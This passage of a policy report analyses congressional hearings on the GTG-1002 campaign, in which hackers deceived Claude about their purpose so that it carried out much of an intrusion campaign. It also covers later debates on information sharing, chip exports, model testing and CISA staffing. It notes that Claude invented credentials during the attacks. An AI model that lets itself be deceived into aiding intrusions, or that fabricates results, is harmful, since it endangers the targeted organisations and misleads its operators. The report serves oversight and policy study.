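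Graham, by contrast, wrote that the operators had targeted about thirty systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". CyberScoop had also described the targets as organisations around the world. If "foreign" means non-American, the United States government was not among the targets. The "global companies" could plausibly have included American ones, since Anthropic had mentioned large technology companies in November. But Graham identified no American target, so Magaziner and Coates stated as fact something that the evidence before them did not establish.

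The speakers may have confused the use of an American model with an attack on American organisations. Graham stressed that the hackers had misused an American model running on American infrastructure. That alone could justify a homeland security committee's interest, but it is different from a break-in at an American company or agency. The difference mattered because Magaziner used the supposed attack on American organisations to argue against selling advanced chips to China. Graham did not correct him, and no member asked Graham outright whether any American organisation was among the thirty targets or the few the hackers got into.

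### Subjects the members left alone

The chairmen's letter had emphasized Claude's share of the work, the successful break-ins and the credentials Claude invented. Brecheen repeated the figure of 80 to 90 percent for Claude's share, but no one asked how Anthropic had calculated it. The members also didn't ask who the victims were, how many there were or what the hackers took. Graham could have given an exact number without naming victims publicly. The invented credentials came up only in his prepared statement. Asking how often they had misled the operators would have directly tested the claim of autonomy.

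The letter also mentioned Anthropic's ten-day response, but Magaziner asked about the period before it. No one asked how soon Anthropic had notified the victims, or whether any of them had been warned in time to stop a theft.

Strong asked Hansen whether concentrating sensitive government work in the cloud created new risks. Hansen replied that the move to the cloud was helping to clear away old, poorly maintained software, which has caused many past weaknesses. Nobody raised attackers' large-scale misuse of rented cloud computers, one of the subjects the chairmen had listed in their letter to Kurian.

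Members could still submit written questions, and the record contains seven, none about the attack. All came from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who was present but did not speak. He asked Graham how to keep safety and security measures for AI models up with advances in quantum computing. Graham answered with policy recommendations and cited the campaign only as evidence that hackers were already probing the most advanced models.

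## What the participants wanted government to do, and what came of it

Both parties at the hearing wanted companies and government to share more information about threats, and nobody objected to using AI for defence. Democrats also wanted to stop advanced chip sales to China, set binding standards for AI developers and reverse staff losses at CISA.

### Partnership and AI for defenders

The Republican chairmen argued for partnership with industry because companies are likely to see an attack first. Companies run most of the networks that hackers target, and an AI developer discovered this campaign. Ogles added that Chinese companies must share their innovations with the state immediately, so the United States needs voluntary cooperation to keep up. He acknowledged that competing companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. Brecheen wanted federal agencies to adopt private companies'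 best practices and to share threat information sooner with each other and with industry.

Hansen made the fullest case for AI in defence. He argued that AI could reverse the advantage attackers have from needing to succeed only once, because it can find and repair flaws at a scale that people cannot match. Google's Big Sleep tool had already found a flaw that attackers knew about and planned to use, and Google reported it in time for a repair. Hansen's first priority for government was to replace old systems, which he said account for most successful attacks. Google sells cloud services to organisations that modernise, so it would profit if government followed this advice.

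Graham also wanted defenders to have access to AI models. He asked the government to identify the infrastructure that most needs protection, so companies could focus on protecting it. Anthropic sells Claude to cybersecurity companies, and the chip controls it supports would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Coates, whose investments in security start-ups gain when organisations buy new defences, also wanted more automated defence. But better detection will not solve the slow and incomplete repairs he described. He cited Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of the flaws on CISA's priority list in a median of five days.

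Figures from the following June support Coates's concern. Jack Cable, whose company Corridor sells tools for securing AI-written code, told Ogles's subcommittee that only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with Mythos and disclosed had a fix (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Many of the reports were probably recent, since Anthropic had only begun giving selected companies access to Mythos in April. Still, defenders need people and money to fix flaws as well as models to find them. Cable asked Congress to fund a multi-billion-dollar programme to rewrite and maintain critical open-source software.

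Ogles ended the December hearing by proposing an outside working group that would report back to Congress and include members of both parties. He said that without continuing conversations, promises to share information were "all platitudes". In his June opening statement, he listed roundtables, hearings and briefings with AI laboratories and security companies, but did not mention the working group.

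### Information sharing and the 2015 law

Strong asked the witnesses what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA should do first if resources were limited. Graham and Coates chose information sharing, Hansen chose modernisation, and Zervigon chose the network connections that carry the most important data.

The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Thanedar asked for a ten-year extension, which he said would give companies certainty. Hansen and Coates supported a long-term renewal, and Hansen also wanted to strengthen the information-sharing centres for industries such as health care and energy.

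Graham wanted dedicated channels between AI developers and government, like those in critical infrastructure sectors. He told Brecheen that companies needed to share what they knew about new model capabilities before an attack and evidence after it. Such channels would need a clear recipient, but Luttrell complained that the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments passed responsibility for communications security to one another, and that he could not find anyone "running point".

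The law first expired on 30 September 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic noticed the campaign. A temporary funding law extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). Congress missed that deadline. On 3 February President Trump signed a spending law that renewed the act until 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

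Retroactive protection helps companies that shared data during a lapse, but a company deciding whether to share cannot count on Congress to provide it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that repeated short renewals made it hard for companies to plan. Congress then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 in another stopgap bill, DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

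The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal of the information-sharing law only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the law with CISA, the agency whose past contacts with social media companies prompted Paul's complaint.

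Garbarino's own bill would renew the law through 2035. His committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but by October 2026 it had not reached the House floor. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, wrote that the House version of the annual defence bill also contains a ten-year extension, while the Senate version does not. Thirty-five business groups urged negotiators on 1 November to keep the extension, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Starks noted that a change in committee leadership could alter the law's prospects in 2027, but the law expires before then, in December.

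The uncertainty seems to have done less harm than the warnings suggested. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants. He also wanted Congress to update the law's definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission.

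Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include Anthropic and Google, told the June hearing that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. The existing law's antitrust protection evidently did not reassure them, so renewing the law unchanged would leave part of the AI companies' problem unsolved.

### Chip exports and the hackers' choice of Claude

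Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. Thanedar and Magaziner argued that this would give the United States' most active cyber adversary the computing power it needed to build better hacking tools. Thanedar cited a Justice Department warning that China planned to use AI chips to modernise its military and design weapons of mass destruction. Magaziner wanted to withhold the H200s at least until Washington could verify that China would not use them in attacks. Nobody in the room accepted his invitation to defend the sale.

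Graham supported export controls but did not mention the H200. He argued that the controls had kept American models ahead by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. The hackers therefore "had to use our systems", where Anthropic could detect them, ban their accounts and warn others. If Chinese companies could train equally capable models, hackers could use those instead, avoiding American safeguards and detection by American developers.

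This argument's weak point is its claim that the hackers had no choice. In the same statement, Graham wrote that they "likely" used Claude for its coding and agentic abilities, and that many available models could soon support such an attack. That suggests they chose Claude because they preferred the best tool, not because they lacked an alternative. Brecheen expected attackers to "find other ways to access this technology" whatever safeguards American companies adopted.

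Testimony in June 2026 supports Brecheen. Sandra Joyce of Google told the subcommittee that a cyber criminal had built software around an existing model and used it to write an exploit, without access to the newest models. Cable said open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a couple of months behind the best closed ones. Meserole estimated that the American lead over foreign models, once 12 to 18 months, had shrunk to perhaps four to six, and thought that distillation had contributed.

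But if attackers can turn to other models, the quality of those models matters. Chip controls could keep them some months behind American models, giving defenders time to fix the flaws that American models find. This is a better case for controls than Graham's claim that they forced the hackers to work where Anthropic could see them. Anthropic still took two weeks to notice the campaign, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

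Coates agreed with Magaziner's concern and added one about Chinese models inside American software. He cited research by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. He wanted software suppliers to disclose which AI models they had used and where those models came from. By June the committee had opened a joint investigation of Chinese models with the House select committee on China, and Ogles asked witnesses whether companies should check a model's origin as they check other software.

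Ogles did not take a position on the chip sale. He wanted countries in South America, Africa and Europe to rely on American technology, but said chips raised the question of what to share and what to hold back, which was "probably not a conversation that we can have in this setting". Hansen had similarly argued for exports, saying American technology should be "the railroad gauge of the 21st Century". Countries that build on American products come to depend on American suppliers. This is a reasonable argument for selling to allies, but it gives little support to selling chips to China, which Ogles called the threat to the West and the developing world.

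In his written answers in 2026, Graham asked Congress to maintain and strengthen the controls, which he called the most important structural safeguard available. No one at the hearing had defended the sales, but by June Congress had not passed a law against them. Magaziner said a Republican-led bill to stop them had passed in committee but had not reached the House floor, and he suggested that members force a vote.

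### Testing models and setting standards

Graham asked Congress to put CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, into law. In his written answers, he also called for permanent authorisation and more resources. He argued that intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy know things about adversaries that companies do not, so government testers can recognise dangers that a developer might miss. Testing before release also gives the government early notice of what a model can do. CAISI currently depends on companies' voluntary agreement.

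A permanent CAISI would not by itself make testing compulsory, and Graham did not ask for compulsory testing. He also proposed that the largest developers disclose how they assess national security risks, what tests they run and what they find. These measures would help the government prepare, but they might not have stopped GTG-1002. The hackers deceived Claude about the purpose of their work, and a test of a model's hacking ability does not show whether a company can recognise a dishonest user.

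Magaziner wanted a national baseline of safety standards for commercial AI products. He welcomed companies' own efforts but did not think the country should rely on them alone. In reply, Hansen described Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of security practices that any company can adopt, and an industry coalition that publishes tools for applying such practices. Shared practices can spread faster than legislation, and engineers can revise them as attacks change. But a careless developer can ignore them, so Hansen's answer did not address Magaziner's concern.

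McIver asked Coates about an executive order against state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome. Coates warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow companies down, particularly in responding to a breach. He also wanted clear "rules of the road" and transparency from developers. A single federal standard could satisfy both him and Magaziner. Whether to remove state rules before Congress agrees on a replacement is a harder question.

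By June 2026 the debate had moved to Mythos, which Anthropic had shared with selected organisations so they could fix their systems before others gained access. Large financial institutions had told Magaziner that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary system for early government access. Magaziner welcomed the order but asked what would happen if the next developer sold a dangerous model to the highest bidder.

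Cable preferred the voluntary approach, arguing that wider access lets defenders use new models before attackers do. His argument is strongest for models close in ability to those anyone can already download. It does not resolve Magaziner's worry about a developer whose model is well ahead of the rest. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, by then the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them. She opposed overriding state laws in the meantime and praised an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of leading AI developers.

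The order also left open CAISI's place in the system. Magaziner understood the order to give the Treasury the main role in vetting models, and had heard of draft legislation that would give the task to the Commerce Department. He said Michael McCaul, a Republican, had pointed out that CISA's founders planned a similar role for CISA. Meserole did not choose among the agencies, but said the work required expertise that CAISI had developed.

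### CISA's staff and the department's own use of AI

Thompson argued that the administration was weakening CISA, the agency on which cooperation with industry depends. In his statement for the record, he wrote that CISA had lost hundreds of employees in 2025 and that the administration had illegally tried to fire staff who work with companies during the government shutdown. Walkinshaw added that the government had driven out engineers and AI experts, and that short-term recruits from industry could not repair the damage. Their concerns also bear on the Republicans' proposals, because faster sharing requires people to receive reports, check them and send out warnings.

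No Republican responded to this at the hearing. Starks reported that the administration has criticised CISA's earlier work on disinformation as a threat to free speech, and that the Biden administration denied this and said the work had already ended. That dispute does not explain why the agency would need fewer people to help companies defend their networks.

In October 2026 Daniel said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars" for federal cybersecurity. Thompson said the White House had proposed cutting another 900 positions from the agency in its 2027 budget, Newsday's Billy House reported in *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (2026). While the administration was trying to reduce CISA's staff, Trump's June order told the agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

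Ramirez objected to the Department of Homeland Security's own uses of AI. In her statement for the December hearing, she described the department's use of facial recognition against immigrants in Chicago, a $9.2 million contract with the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and AI-assisted reviews of social media. She wanted limits on government use of AI and on what developers let their customers do with it. Her objections had little to do with GTG-1002, but they bear on the proposals for closer partnership because the department could use the same tools to protect networks and to watch people.

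Her concern received more attention in June. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommended AI models built specifically for cybersecurity, which would be harder to use for surveillance. He also wanted federal agents to obtain a warrant before searching for Americans' messages in data collected under Section 702, a foreign intelligence surveillance law. These limits would still allow the defensive uses the chairmen wanted.

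### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Zervigon asked Congress to fund the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately and bring forward the deadlines. He argued that an adversary can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break current encryption. If that is five years away, any data that must stay secret for longer is already at risk, so his argument does not depend on predicting the date. His company, Quantum Xchange, which stands to profit from earlier deadlines, was working with Customs and Border Protection to introduce the new encryption across the agency's network in 2026.

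Zervigon thought agencies should spend less time on inventories and begin with the network connections they already know carry sensitive data. Coates put more weight on planning. He wrote that organisations have to list the encryption they use, update long-lived equipment and check that everything still works together, a process that takes years. An agency can start by protecting its most important connections while it compiles the inventory it still needs to find older encryption elsewhere.

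In his written answer in 2026, Zervigon added two requests based on his work with federal agencies. He wanted the committee to require that different suppliers' products work together and that agencies be able to replace an algorithm quickly if someone breaks it. Coates wanted the government to move its own systems first and then use its purchasing power to make suppliers follow.

### The committee's AI work in 2026

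The committee held at least two closed briefings on advanced AI in the spring of 2026, one with Anthropic and OpenAI and another with Anthropic alone on 13 May. Graham helped lead the May briefing, which included a live demonstration of Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Members of both parties focused on keeping the American lead in computing power. They also asked whether CISA was using Mythos, which it reportedly was not, although the National Security Agency was.

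Garbarino described one closed demonstration as "scary". Mythos followed Anthropic's instruction to exploit a weakness in a bank's systems and take money out of accounts, then repaired the weakness. He supported Trump's executive order and a proposed federal framework for AI regulation, but admitted, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) took his remarks from Punchbowl News.

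New models gave the committee enough reason to return to the subject. When Ogles opened the June hearing, he cited Mythos-class models, the executive order and the spread of Chinese models. He did not mention GTG-1002 or attribute the committee's work to the 2025 letter.

In September Garbarino released a 103-page committee report on threats to the country in the 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the part on AI, the committee warned that AI had made complex attacks easier for unsophisticated attackers, and that the gap between a tool that helps an operator and a system that does much of the work itself would keep narrowing, House reported.

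Ogles's subcommittee has scheduled another hearing for 10 December 2026, the day before the information-sharing law is due to expire. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses: Rob Lee of the industrial security company Dragos, Stacy O'Mara of Armadin, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute. The hearing will cover advanced AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident.
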